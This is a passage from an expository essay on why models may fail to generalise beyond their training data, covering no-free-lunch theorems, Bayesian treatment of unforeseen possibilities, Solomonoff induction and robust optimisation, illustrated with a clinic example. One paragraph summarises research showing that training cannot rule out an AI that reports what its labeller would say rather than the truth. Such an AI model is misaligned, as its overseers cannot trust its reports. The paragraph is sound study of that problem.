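the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series. The typical gap is 0.0016. At x = 3π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on the range from −π to π and tested them between π and 3π. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

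| Model | Training data | Error inside the range | Error outside, if the truth is the sine | Error outside, if the truth is the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with x as input | sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Same network with sin x and cos x as inputs | sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial with few terms | polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

The two networks fit the training data equally well. The second predicts the sine correctly because its inputs repeat every 2π, so values of x outside the training range produce the same inputs as values inside it. This assumes that the process is periodic. If the true process were the polynomial, the assumption would be false and the error would be almost 100%.

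The experiment had no noise, so exact measurements could in principle tell the two curves apart, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not apply to it. Even so, cross-validation, a standard selection method, sometimes chose the wrong formula. In 300 trials with data from a sine curve, choosing among a periodic formula, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line, it selected the periodic formula 244 times and a polynomial 56 times. When Aguilar and colleagues instead scored the candidates on a few points just outside the training range, the periodic formula won every time.

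### Later data, physics and simplicity

One objection to the first premise is that a procedure can also use new data as it arrives. At the clinic, a few diagnoses made after the change would be enough to choose between the two inputs. Among patients whose inputs disagree, the test is right for 80% in world A and the visit record is right for 90% in world B. If the builders took five such patients and kept whichever input was right more often, they would choose correctly 94% of the time in world A and 99% in world B.

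The objection is sound, but it concerns a different decision. The two-worlds argument shows a limit on what anyone can ensure before the change. If people can correct a mistake quickly and easily, that limit may not matter much. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is "no" for every case except one, and nobody knows which one. A learner that always answers "no" until the exception appears makes only one mistake, but no data from before the exception can reveal when it will come. Whether one mistake is acceptable depends on how much harm it does.

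A different objection to the second premise is that people know things that are not in the data, and this knowledge may exclude one of two futures that fit the clinic's data equally well. For example, Aguilar and colleagues used 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A neural network with orbit size and stellar mass as inputs had an error of 7% on the close planets and 79% on the distant ones. Kepler's third law implies that the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of orbit size and stellar mass. A linear regression in that form had an error of about 4% on both groups.

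Physicists also learned Kepler's law from past data, and a sceptic could imagine a world in which it stops holding tomorrow. Taken that far, the two-worlds argument becomes David Hume's problem of induction, and it gives no special reason to worry about planets or clinics. How much the argument matters in practice depends on whether the second world is a serious possibility. Kepler's law has held for many different orbits, which is a good reason to apply it to planets slightly further out, but no comparably reliable law describes how clinics book appointments.

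Preferring simple explanations is a more general, and sensible, way to exclude a vast number of bizarre futures. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) shows that real datasets are highly compressible, which random data almost never are, and that neural networks also favour simple patterns. A preference for simplicity does not decide between worlds A and B, though, because each contains one ordinary change. If anything, it favours a third future in which nothing at the clinic changes and the visit record is still the best guide.

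It is also not always clear which explanation is simpler. The sine is shorter to write than the polynomial in a language that has a symbol for it, but longer in one that has only arithmetic. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's related point that past data always contain several patterns one could extend into the future, and that these lead to different predictions. Advice to continue the pattern is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pattern to continue.

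### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Someone could accept all of this and still think that 67% in both worlds is good enough. In that case the third premise does no harm, because a mixed rule is acceptable in either future. But the builders could calculate the mixture only because they had a list of two worlds. If the visit record is right for a share v of patients and the test for a share t, the mixed rule's accuracy is

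(3v + 4t)/7.

If both inputs become useless, the mixed rule's accuracy is 50%. Suppose instead that the test fails and the clinic starts inviting healthy people for frequent check-ups, so that the visit record is right for only 10% of patients. The mixed rule's accuracy is then 33%. Tossing a coin for every patient is right half the time in any world, and no rule can guarantee higher accuracy if every world is possible.

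Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, look for a guarantee between these extremes. They want to use data from large hospitals to build diagnostic tools for rural areas that have little data. They point out that an absolute guarantee is impossible, because if all the observed hospitals have identical patients and the rural population is very different, the hospital data give little reason to expect the tools to work there.

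Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a relative guarantee. First, set a maximum error, β, and discard every candidate rule that exceeds it at any of the observed hospitals. The learned rule must then do about as well in any new place as the worst of the remaining candidates does there:

error in the new place ≤ highest error there of any remaining candidate + a small margin.

This guarantee is strong if the observed hospitals are varied enough to rule out every candidate that would fail in the new place, but otherwise it is empty.

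Suppose β is 20% and the only candidates at the clinic are the visit-record rule and the test rule. Their errors on the past data are 10% and 20%, so both remain. The visit-record rule has an error of 50% in world A, and the test rule has an error of 50% in world B, so the guaranteed error in either world is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Suppose the builders also have records from a second clinic that already uses the new booking system. The visit-record rule has an error of 50% there, so they discard it. The guaranteed error then falls to 20% in world A, apart from the margin, but stays at 50% in world B. The second clinic's records helped because that clinic had already gone through the change that was coming in world A.

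Collecting more cases at the same hospitals would not strengthen the guarantee. Even if the builders knew each hospital's distribution exactly, they could not discard any candidate that met the standard at every hospital. They still need enough data to identify the candidates that meet it, and in the worst case the amount required grows in proportion to the number of hospitals multiplied by a measure of how rich the set of candidates is. If a candidate is allowed to fail at a small fixed share of the hospitals, the amount does not grow with the number of hospitals.

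A small labelled sample from the new place may not help much either. Dwork and colleagues show that, in the worst case, such a sample does not substantially reduce the data needed from the old hospitals until it is large enough to learn from on its own. Five patients are enough to decide between two rules when the two possible worlds are known, but not to search a rich set of rules when we don't know what has changed.

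### Absurd worlds and plausible ones

The two-worlds argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible way of labelling unseen cases. Critics have long objected to that average because nearly all the worlds in it are random noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote one group of critics who describe it as a universe "in which learning is impossible". Failure in such a universe is not a reason to give up a useful method.

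Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that nobody has justified the average. They defend the weaker claim that, for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This claim does not depend on the average. The two-worlds argument is of this kind, since it gives no weight to random worlds and requires only two futures, both of which can be ordinary. Aguilar and colleagues emphasise that assuming the world is smooth or regular removes the no-free-lunch problem but not this one, because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth.

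Yang and colleagues show that past data can fail to identify the right rule even when there are only three candidates. Given any three different yes-or-no rules for an endless supply of cases, at least two must give the same answer on each case. Since there are infinitely many cases and only three pairs of rules, some pair must agree on infinitely many cases. Suppose the training set consists of a million of these. If one of the two rules is true, a learner cannot tell which from the training data. The rules differ on some later case, so any prediction the learner makes there will be wrong under one of them. The same argument holds for a training set of any size.

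Evidence suggests that real training data are often similarly unhelpful. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes a phenomenon that D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that are indistinguishable when validated on data like the training data but behave differently in use. A stress test, which deliberately changes the conditions, can tell them apart. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest such test that decides between two candidate models. At the clinic, a trial of the new booking system would have been an ideal stress test, but someone would first have had to think of testing a change in booking.

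*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the goals of AI systems. Suppose developers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies give the right answer on every training example, but they give different answers when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that a training method cannot guarantee the first, honest policy if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training. The theorem leaves open whether developers could find out which policy a system has learned by examining its internal workings.

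How much this argument should worry someone depends on how likely each world is. Suppose the clinic expects exactly one of the changes and gives world A a probability q. Following the visit record then has an expected accuracy of 0.9 − 0.4q, and following the test 0.5 + 0.3q. The record is the better choice unless q is above 4/7, or about 57%. Someone with good reason to think q is low can keep using the record, but that reason has to come from outside the clinic's past data, which are the same in both worlds.

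### Why models often generalise anyway

Models still often do well in new environments, because the linking assumptions behind them are often true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point about learning algorithms in general. People who use empirical risk minimisation supply a set of candidate rules as well as data, and guarantees like Vapnik's justify the method relative to that set. This justification does not require a proof that conditions everywhere favour learning.

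One can sometimes prove that extrapolation will succeed, given an explicit assumption that links the observed cases to the unseen ones. For example, suppose that a rule accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and that a machine with at most q internal states can apply it by reading one symbol at a time. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that the correct answers for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols then determine the rule for strings of every length. If the machine has ten states, the answers for all strings of up to 18 symbols are enough. The limit on the number of states links the short strings to the long ones.

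Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in images of stained tissue from three hospitals. They measured the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. This was 99.8% for new images from the same hospitals but only 75.4% at a hospital it had not seen. The hospitals stained their samples differently, and converting all the images to a common stain colour raised the figure at the new hospital to 98.4%. The researchers had assumed that the stains differed between hospitals but the signs of a tumour did not, and this was close enough to the truth for the conversion to work. An arbitrary change of colours lowered the figure from 75.4% to 63.1%.

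An assumption that is only partly right can also do harm. In another set of tests, Aguilar and colleagues used artificial data in which four periodic inputs jointly determined the outcome. Models given the correct periodic form for only some of the inputs did worse outside the training range than models given no periodic form. In a related test, they gave a model the right kind of form but a frequency 10% too low. Outside the training range, its error was about 30 times that of a model with the correct frequency. Inside the range, its error was half that of the other model, so anyone comparing the two on data from that range would have chosen the one that did worse outside it.

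## Whether probabilities can be given to possibilities nobody has listed

If either the visit record or the lab test is about to fail, the clinic's choice between them depends on whether the chance of world A, in which the record fails, is above 4/7. The past data don't give that chance, but many economists and statisticians would say the builders can supply it from their own beliefs. It is less clear that they could do so for a change nobody has described.

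### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for this view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His model has a list of possible states of the world, a set of acts, and an outcome for each act in each state. He assumed that a rational person's preferences obey certain rules. One is that someone who would prefer an act if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer that act when they don't know. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all the rules chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every outcome a value, and picked the act with the highest expected value. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits Savage with making this a compelling account of how people should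 behave.

The economist Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Radical uncertainty*, from SUERF, a European finance research network, quotes his view that we may treat people as if they "assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

Bets can reveal these probabilities. Suppose a builder can choose between winning £100 if the clinic changes its booking system and winning £100 if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart. A builder who chooses the first bet gives the change a probability of at least 1/4, and further bets can narrow the figure down.

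This shows that the builders can have a probability for world A, but not what it should be. Savage's theorem derives probabilities from choices. A builder who keeps using the visit record acts as if the chance of world A is at most 4/7, and one who switches to the test acts as if it is at least 4/7. Both can obey every rule, so the theorem doesn't help a builder who hasn't decided yet.

### Probabilities for things nobody has thought of

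A bet needs terms that both sides understand, and Savage's model needs a list of possible states. John Kay and Mervyn King argue that some events can't meet these conditions. In Prospect's *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (2020), they write that nobody could talk about the probability of the wheel's invention before it existed, because "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel", and that afterwards there was nothing left to be uncertain about.

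Kay (2016) had already made a similar point against Friedman in *Radical uncertainty*, arguing that Friedman would not have understood a description of a smartphone in 1976, let alone been able to estimate the chance that someone would invent it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) likewise hold that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities they never imagine.

The argument works for specific inventions but not for broad classes of them. Someone living before the wheel could have expected that people would eventually find an easier way to move heavy loads. Kay and King themselves warned, in a book finished before the COVID-19 pandemic, of an epidemic caused by "a virus which does not yet exist". Nobody could have described that virus, but Kay and King had good reason to expect one. They therefore classify the pandemic as a known unknown, but deny that there is any sensible answer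 to how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 had been.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, even though a theory nobody had yet conceived fit the evidence equally well. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. If he is right, it is a mistake to divide all of our belief among the theories we can list. But we can't learn from the history of science what the missing theories predict.

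### When the list grows

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study what should happen to someone's probabilities when they learn of a new possibility. They count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone's awareness can grow by refinement, which means dividing a known possibility into finer ones, or by expansion, which means discovering a possibility that is inconsistent with everything on the list. The booking system is a case of expansion if the builders listed only the possibilities that nothing will change and that the lab test will change.

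The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they named reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that were already on the list, their relative probability should stay the same:

P(A)/P(B) before the discovery = P(A)/P(B) after it.

Suppose the builders give "nothing changes" 80% and "the test's supplier changes a chemical" 20%. Somebody then mentions that there might be a new booking system, and the builders give that 25%. The other two possibilities must share the remaining 75% in the old ratio of four to one, so they get 60% and 15%.

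Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the comparison between old ones. In their example, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you were already aware of both possibilities. Defenders of the rule could reply that it applies only when the discovery has no such relevance, but then someone has to judge in each case whether it applies.

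Even where the rule works, it only determines how the builders divide the remaining 75%. They had to come up with the 25% themselves, and could do so only after someone had mentioned booking systems.

### A hypothesis called "something else"

To prepare for the discovery, the builders could add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else happens", to the list and give it a probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all for every possibility a person is unaware of makes sense, because it would have to be defined against a complete set of possibilities that nobody can survey. De Canson disagrees, arguing in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism with catch-alls is well suited to growing awareness. On this view, every discovery is a refinement that divides a vague possibility into more definite ones.

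The dispute matters less for decisions than it might seem, because Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for whatever a person suspects they have left out. They think people can reasonably expect surprises in new or complex situations, especially if similar situations have surprised them before. In one of their examples, a policymaker considers cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Going ahead might seem better under every possibility on the policymaker's list, but the policymaker might still refuse because the unlisted possibilities seem too dangerous.

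At the clinic, a weight for the catch-all is not enough to choose a rule. Suppose the builders give "something else" a probability r, and otherwise expect no change, in which case the visit record is 10 percentage points more accurate than the test. Let d be the number of points by which the record would be more accurate than the test, on average, if something else happened. Then

expected advantage of the record = 10 × (1 − r) + d × r.

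The words "something else" don't give a value for d. If "something else" has the same effect as the new booking system, d is −30, and the test is the better choice when r is above 25%. If it has the same effect as the faulty chemical, d is +40, and the record is better whatever r is.

The builders also cannot easily revise r as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule requires the probability of each new observation under each hypothesis. If the record's accuracy fell from 90% to 87% one month, the builders could calculate how likely that was if nothing had changed, but not how likely it was given "something else". Steele and Stefánsson show that one can use the policymaker's refusal to infer how bad she must expect the unlisted outcomes to be. Like Savage's theorem, this inference recovers an attitude that someone already has.

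### Counting the kinds seen only once

It is possible to get a probability for the unlisted from data. Alan Turing devised a method for doing so during his wartime work on codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has logged n incidents, and n₁ kinds of incident have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁/n.

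With 1,000 incidents and 40 kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is 4%.

The method works because, if the incidents are independent and come from an unchanging source, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last. The last incident was new to the log only if none of the other 999 was of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the incidents. So 40 in 1,000 is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the last incident was new. The chance that the next one will be new is lower, on average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

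This shows that probability can apply to events that nobody has described. If the true chance that an incident is of a new kind is 4%, the chance of at least one new kind among the next 50 incidents is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%, so the company would be unwise to prepare only for the kinds in its log.

But the estimate depends on the source of incidents staying the same. If a new booking system began to cause half of all incidents, all of them of new kinds, the chance would rise from 4% to 52%, and nobody could tell from the old log. The estimate also depends on how finely people classify incidents. A company that logs every software fault as "software" will find fewer kinds that have occurred only once than a company that logs each bug separately. The estimate covers only how often new kinds occur, not how much harm they do, and it doesn't provide a value for d.

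### Treating future discoveries like past ones

Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, suggests a way to estimate the direction of unknown considerations as well. In his example, Andrew keeps learning things that bear on whether to donate blood. He assigns each a positive weight if it favours donating and a negative one if it doesn't.

| What Andrew learns | Weight | Total so far |
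|---|---|---|
| Donors have needles stuck in them | −1 | −1 |
| Donated blood saves lives | +3 | +2 |
| The people saved go on to damage the environment | −5 | −3 |
| Human activity kills individual wild animals | −2 | −5 |
| Wild animals suffer greatly anyway, and humans reduce their numbers | +10 | +5 |
| Giving blood takes time | −1 | +4 |

The first row is Andrew's starting point, and the other five are surprises. Tomasik proposes treating later surprises as draws from the same probability distribution as these five. The five average +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew has a very weak reason to expect future surprises to favour donating. With 100 past surprises and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.6.

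Tomasik himself lists several problems. Andrew doesn't know how many surprises remain, and later ones may be larger than earlier ones. It is also unclear what counts as one surprise. If Andrew split the +10 into +2 for vertebrates and +8 for invertebrates, the average would be 0.83 and the standard error about 1.9, so the estimate would look more precise although he had learned nothing new. Magnus Vinding, whom Tomasik quotes, adds that discoveries depend on one another and can change the values used to judge them. The +10 is an example, because wild animals' suffering mattered to Andrew only after he had come to care about individual animals.

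A deeper problem is that people don't discover considerations at random. In the essay *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) points out that a bias towards action may lead people to think of reasons to act, while some kinds of risk aversion may make the reasons against more noticeable. Personal interests and chance conversations also affect what people discover. To learn from discovering a new objection, a person would need to know how likely they were to discover it under various assumptions about the considerations still missing. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to set those likelihoods.

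DiGiovanni therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and counts an option as better only if it is better under all of them. If the builders' reasonable estimates for world A ran from 40% to 70%, the range would include 4/7, so this test would give them no reason to prefer either rule.

DiGiovanni's essay criticises attempts to improve total welfare across the whole future, but it allows that people can be precise enough on smaller problems, and the clinic's may be one of these. Suppose the builders know of 50 similar systems elsewhere, of which ten failed within three years for unlisted reasons. In eight of the ten, an administrative record stopped being informative, and in the other two a laboratory test did. If their own clinic is like the others, r is 20%, and d is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 40 = −16. The record's expected advantage is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 16 = 4.8 points,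 so they should keep it. They should switch only if r is above about 38%.

The builders can do this calculation without thinking of booking systems, because they need to know only which input fails, not why. This seems to be the strongest argument for giving probabilities to possibilities nobody has listed. It assumes that failures at this clinic will resemble failures elsewhere and that the sample includes the important kinds of failure. A change that made both inputs fail at once, for example, might not yet have happened anywhere.

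### No free lunch, even for learning how to learn

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why experience can't be the whole justification for such assumptions, even though people have relied on simple patterns and similar cases many times and this has usually worked.

They start with a no-free-lunch result that requires only counting. Suppose an unknown function f assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in the same range. We observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them. A Bayesian who began with equal belief in every function would therefore still give each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, even after observing f at every input except 0.

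Most people would guess that f(x) = x and so that f(0) = 0. But the observations also fit

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19, and this gives f(0) = 9. The second function looks contrived. Statistical learning theory recommends a small set of candidates, because a rule from a small set is less likely to fit the data by luck. But each function belongs to a set of 361 candidates. The first set contains all the straight lines, and the second contains the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The theory supports choosing a small set without showing which small set contains a good approximation to the truth.

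Suppose someone has solved many such problems, and the answer was a straight line every time. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when we treat each whole function as one observation. The functions seen so far are compatible with every possible next function, each in equally many ways. This result, which they call meta-no-free-lunch, also applies to evolution. Imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function and survive a day only if they answer that day's number correctly. If the first generation contains every function equally often, those that survive the tests on 4, 8 and 11 have a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new number on the fourth day. Selection improves their chances only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

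A preference for some functions over others must therefore come from something other than the observations. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point against the earlier argument that learning works because real data and neural networks both favour simple patterns. That argument relies on past success, so anyone making it needs a reason to expect the success to continue.

### A mixture of all programs

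Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing preference and the strongest form of the Bayesian reply. It uses every possible computer program as its hypotheses, instead of a list that someone has thought of.

The method predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. At the clinic, the sequence could record whether the visit record was right (1) or wrong (0) for each patient. A predictor's loss on each digit is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 20 bits if it was one in a million.

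Suppose several predictors each have a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture predicts with their weighted average, and it shifts towards those that have done well. The probability that it gives to a whole sequence is at least the weight of any one predictor times the probability that this predictor gives. Taking logarithms,

total loss of the mixture − total loss of predictor i ≤ log₂(1/weight of i).

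This is the mixture's regret bound. It holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and does not grow with the sequence's length.

Solomonoff induction uses programs as predictors and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. If a program of 1,000 bits predicts a billion observations perfectly, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in total. This is a good reply to the argument about the wheel, because nobody has to think of the booking system. Every change that a program can describe already has some weight. Unlike a catch-all, each program also makes predictions, so evidence can count for or against it.

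One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest program for world A takes 20 bits and the shortest for world B takes 22. If we count only those two programs, world A is four times as likely as world B, so its probability is 80% and the builders should follow the test. In a language that reversed the two lengths, world A's probability would be 20% and they should follow the visit record. A program written in one language can run in another if a translator of fixed length is added, so changing languages can change the shortest lengths only by a limited amount. Over a billion observations that amount hardly matters, but here a two-bit change in each length is enough to change which rule the builders should use.

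Also, no computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an answer. Nor can any computable approximation predict every sequence well. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a program that follows the same construction can predict the sequence almost perfectly. Adding that program to the mixture produces a new predictor, for which one can construct another such sequence.

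### What a rival would have to know

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is incomputable and treat it as an ideal to compare real systems with. To deal with the choice of language, they change what counts as a short program by letting programs look things up in a store of background information, q. This store contains everything available to the learner, including programming languages, data and existing models. The complete text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but the instruction to fetch it is short for anyone with an internet connection. The method therefore favours what is accessible to the learner rather than what is simple in an absolute sense.

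Their main theorem compares this version with any rival program p:

extra loss compared with p ≤ information about the data in p that is not in q + a constant.

The information is the number of bits by which access to p would shorten the description of the data for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on the basic computer that runs the programs. A rival that contains the clinic's confidential purchasing plans might do much better, because the plans give the date of the new booking system, but containing a billion random digits would give a rival no such advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that it did not have access to, so nobody can invent a rival like the one with the purchasing plans by cleverness alone.

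This result is strong but relative. Ebtekar and colleagues state that one cannot be sure the method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. If nothing the builders could consult contains any sign of the booking system's arrival, even their best possible predictor may miss it.

### The first surprise

The bound also covers total loss over the whole sequence, so it doesn't specify when the losses occur. Consider a mixture of two programs for the clinic's sequence. One predicts that the visit record will always be right 90% of the time. The other, which has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), predicts 90% until patient 10,001 and 50% after that. Suppose the second program is correct.

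The first 10,000 patients don't change the odds between the two programs, which make the same predictions about all of them. From then on, each patient's result favours the correct program by about 0.74 bits on average:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74.

It takes about 20/0.74 = 27 patients to make up the 20 bits. If the clinic follows the visit record until then, it is right for half of those patients. The test would have been right for 80%, so the clinic makes about eight extra mistakes, and more if the diagnoses take months to confirm. The total extra loss is still at most 20 bits, which is very small if the clinic sees a million patients.

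However, bits measure how unexpected an event was, not how much harm it did. A predictor could use up all 20 bits on one event by giving it a chance of one in a million, then predict perfectly ever after, and still satisfy the bound. For a mild illness, it may be acceptable to make eight extra mistakes while learning that something has changed. But if the first mistake is a disaster from which nobody can recover, there will be no later cases in which to use what was learned.

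## Preparing for a set of futures: worst-case training and stable causes

Forecasts and probabilities don't protect the clinic from its first surprise. Another approach is to choose a rule that does acceptably well in every future in some set, without having to predict which one will happen or how likely each is. The mixed rule that scores 67% in both world A and world B is an example with two futures in the set. Researchers build larger sets by including every future within some distance of the past, sampling many environments, or working out which causes will keep operating as before.

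### Every future within a certain distance

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, looks for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this the ambiguity set and define it as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. For a prediction rule f, the aim is to minimise

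worst-case loss of f = max over Q in the set of (expected loss of f under Q).

The set usually contains every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the past data. With a radius of zero, worst-case training is ordinary empirical risk minimisation. A larger radius covers more futures, but the guaranteed result gets worse or at best stays the same.

Suppose the builders think that next year the visit record could be right for anywhere from 70 to 95% of patients, while the lab test will still be right for 80%. Following the record guarantees only 70%, so the worst-case rule follows the test and scores 80%. If nothing changes, this is 10 points less accurate than following the record. If the new booking system arrives, the record's accuracy falls to 50%, well outside the expected range, but the clinic still gets 80% because the rule doesn't use the record. If the lab test fails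 instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%, and the clinic would have done better without worst-case training.

Here protection reduces accuracy in a single step. If the lowest accuracy that the builders allow for the record is above 80%, the worst-case rule still follows the record, so the clinic loses no accuracy and gains no protection. If it is below 80%, the clinic loses the full 10 points. In other problems the loss grows gradually. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Chemotherapy Scheduling under Asymmetric and Multi-Modal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to choose appointment lengths for treatments of varying duration. The worst-case cost rose steadily with the radius. At a larger radius, one algorithm added a fourth type of appointment to separate out the 360-minute treatments. The extra type cost more to organise but reduced overtime.

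Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show what a decision-maker is trading. For a small radius ε,

worst-case cost ≈ expected cost on past data + g(ε) × sensitivity,

where g is an increasing function and the sensitivity is the rate at which the expected cost rises as the distribution moves in the worst direction. The sensitivity depends on how one measures distance. One measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, the sensitivity is the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs. With a common family of measures called smooth φ-divergences, it is the standard deviation of the cost.

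At the clinic, worst-case training with either total variation or a φ-divergence still chooses the visit record, as training with no protection would, until the radius is so large that tossing a coin is safer. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a correct prediction a loss of 0. The gap between the highest and lowest losses is then 1 for both rules, so total variation penalises them equally. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.3 for the record and 0.4 for the test, so a φ-divergence penalises the test more.

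| Set of futures | Worst-case rule | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record right for 70–95% of patients, test for 80% | Follow the test | 80% |
| Any change within a total variation distance of 0.15 | Follow the record | 75% |
| Either the record or the test becomes useless, but not both | Follow the record in 3/7 of disagreements | 67% |

The shape of the set can therefore matter more than its size. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends building the set from the kinds of shift expected in the task, instead of including every shift within a fixed distance.

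Group DRO does this by dividing the data into groups and minimising the average loss in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives the standard example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water, so an ordinary model relies on the background and does badly on waterbirds in front of land. Group DRO treats each combination of bird and background as a separate group. A model that is right for most cases in every group will still be right for most cases overall if the proportions of the groups change.

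At the clinic, the builders could group patients by illness and visit frequency. A model that follows the visit record is wrong for everyone in two of the four groups, such as ill patients who rarely visit. A model that follows the test is wrong for 20% of each group, which is the lowest worst-group error possible, so group DRO picks the test. The new booking system changes only the sizes of these groups, so this choice gives full protection against it. If the builders had grouped patients by illness and test result instead, group DRO would have picked the visit record, and the clinic would have been safe in world B but not in world A. The builders can choose the right grouping without foreseeing a new booking system, but they must suspect the visit record more than the test.

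Group DRO can still fail if the cases within a group change, as they do when the lab test breaks. Jo and colleagues therefore also allow each group's distribution to move a short distance, and farther for groups with little data. They use a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far cases would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Distributions within this distance can include cases unlike any in the training data, whereas those within a φ-divergence of the past sample can differ only in how common the observed cases are.

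In practice, DRO has often made little difference. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared many methods on data in tables. On the task of predicting sepsis, DRO and an ordinary neural network were both right in 98.8% of cases like the training data and 92.5% of cases from the new environment. LightGBM, an ordinary method based on decision trees, scored 92.8% there. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) likewise cites evidence that robust methods are ineffective against real shifts in such data. One reason may be that, as in the clinic example, a general-purpose set can lead to almost the same rule as no set.

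### Environments from a common pool

Instead of deciding which changes to allow, one can collect data from many environments and assume that the next one will come from the same pool. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, calculate how many environments this takes. They assume that past and future environments are independent random draws from one pool, and that at least one candidate rule has an acceptable error in all of them. Their algorithm picks the rule whose error is lowest in its worst observed environment. After n environments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the pool in which this rule's error is unacceptable is at most of the order of

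(d × log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here d measures how much the candidates differ in which environments they work in. It is the size of the largest set of environments for which, however the set is split into a first and a second group, some candidate clearly succeeds on the first and fails on the second. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

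Choosing the rule with the lowest average error doesn't give this guarantee. In their example, one rule is wrong 30% of the time everywhere, and another is always right in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. The second rule has a lower average error, 25%, but it is no better than chance in half of the environments.

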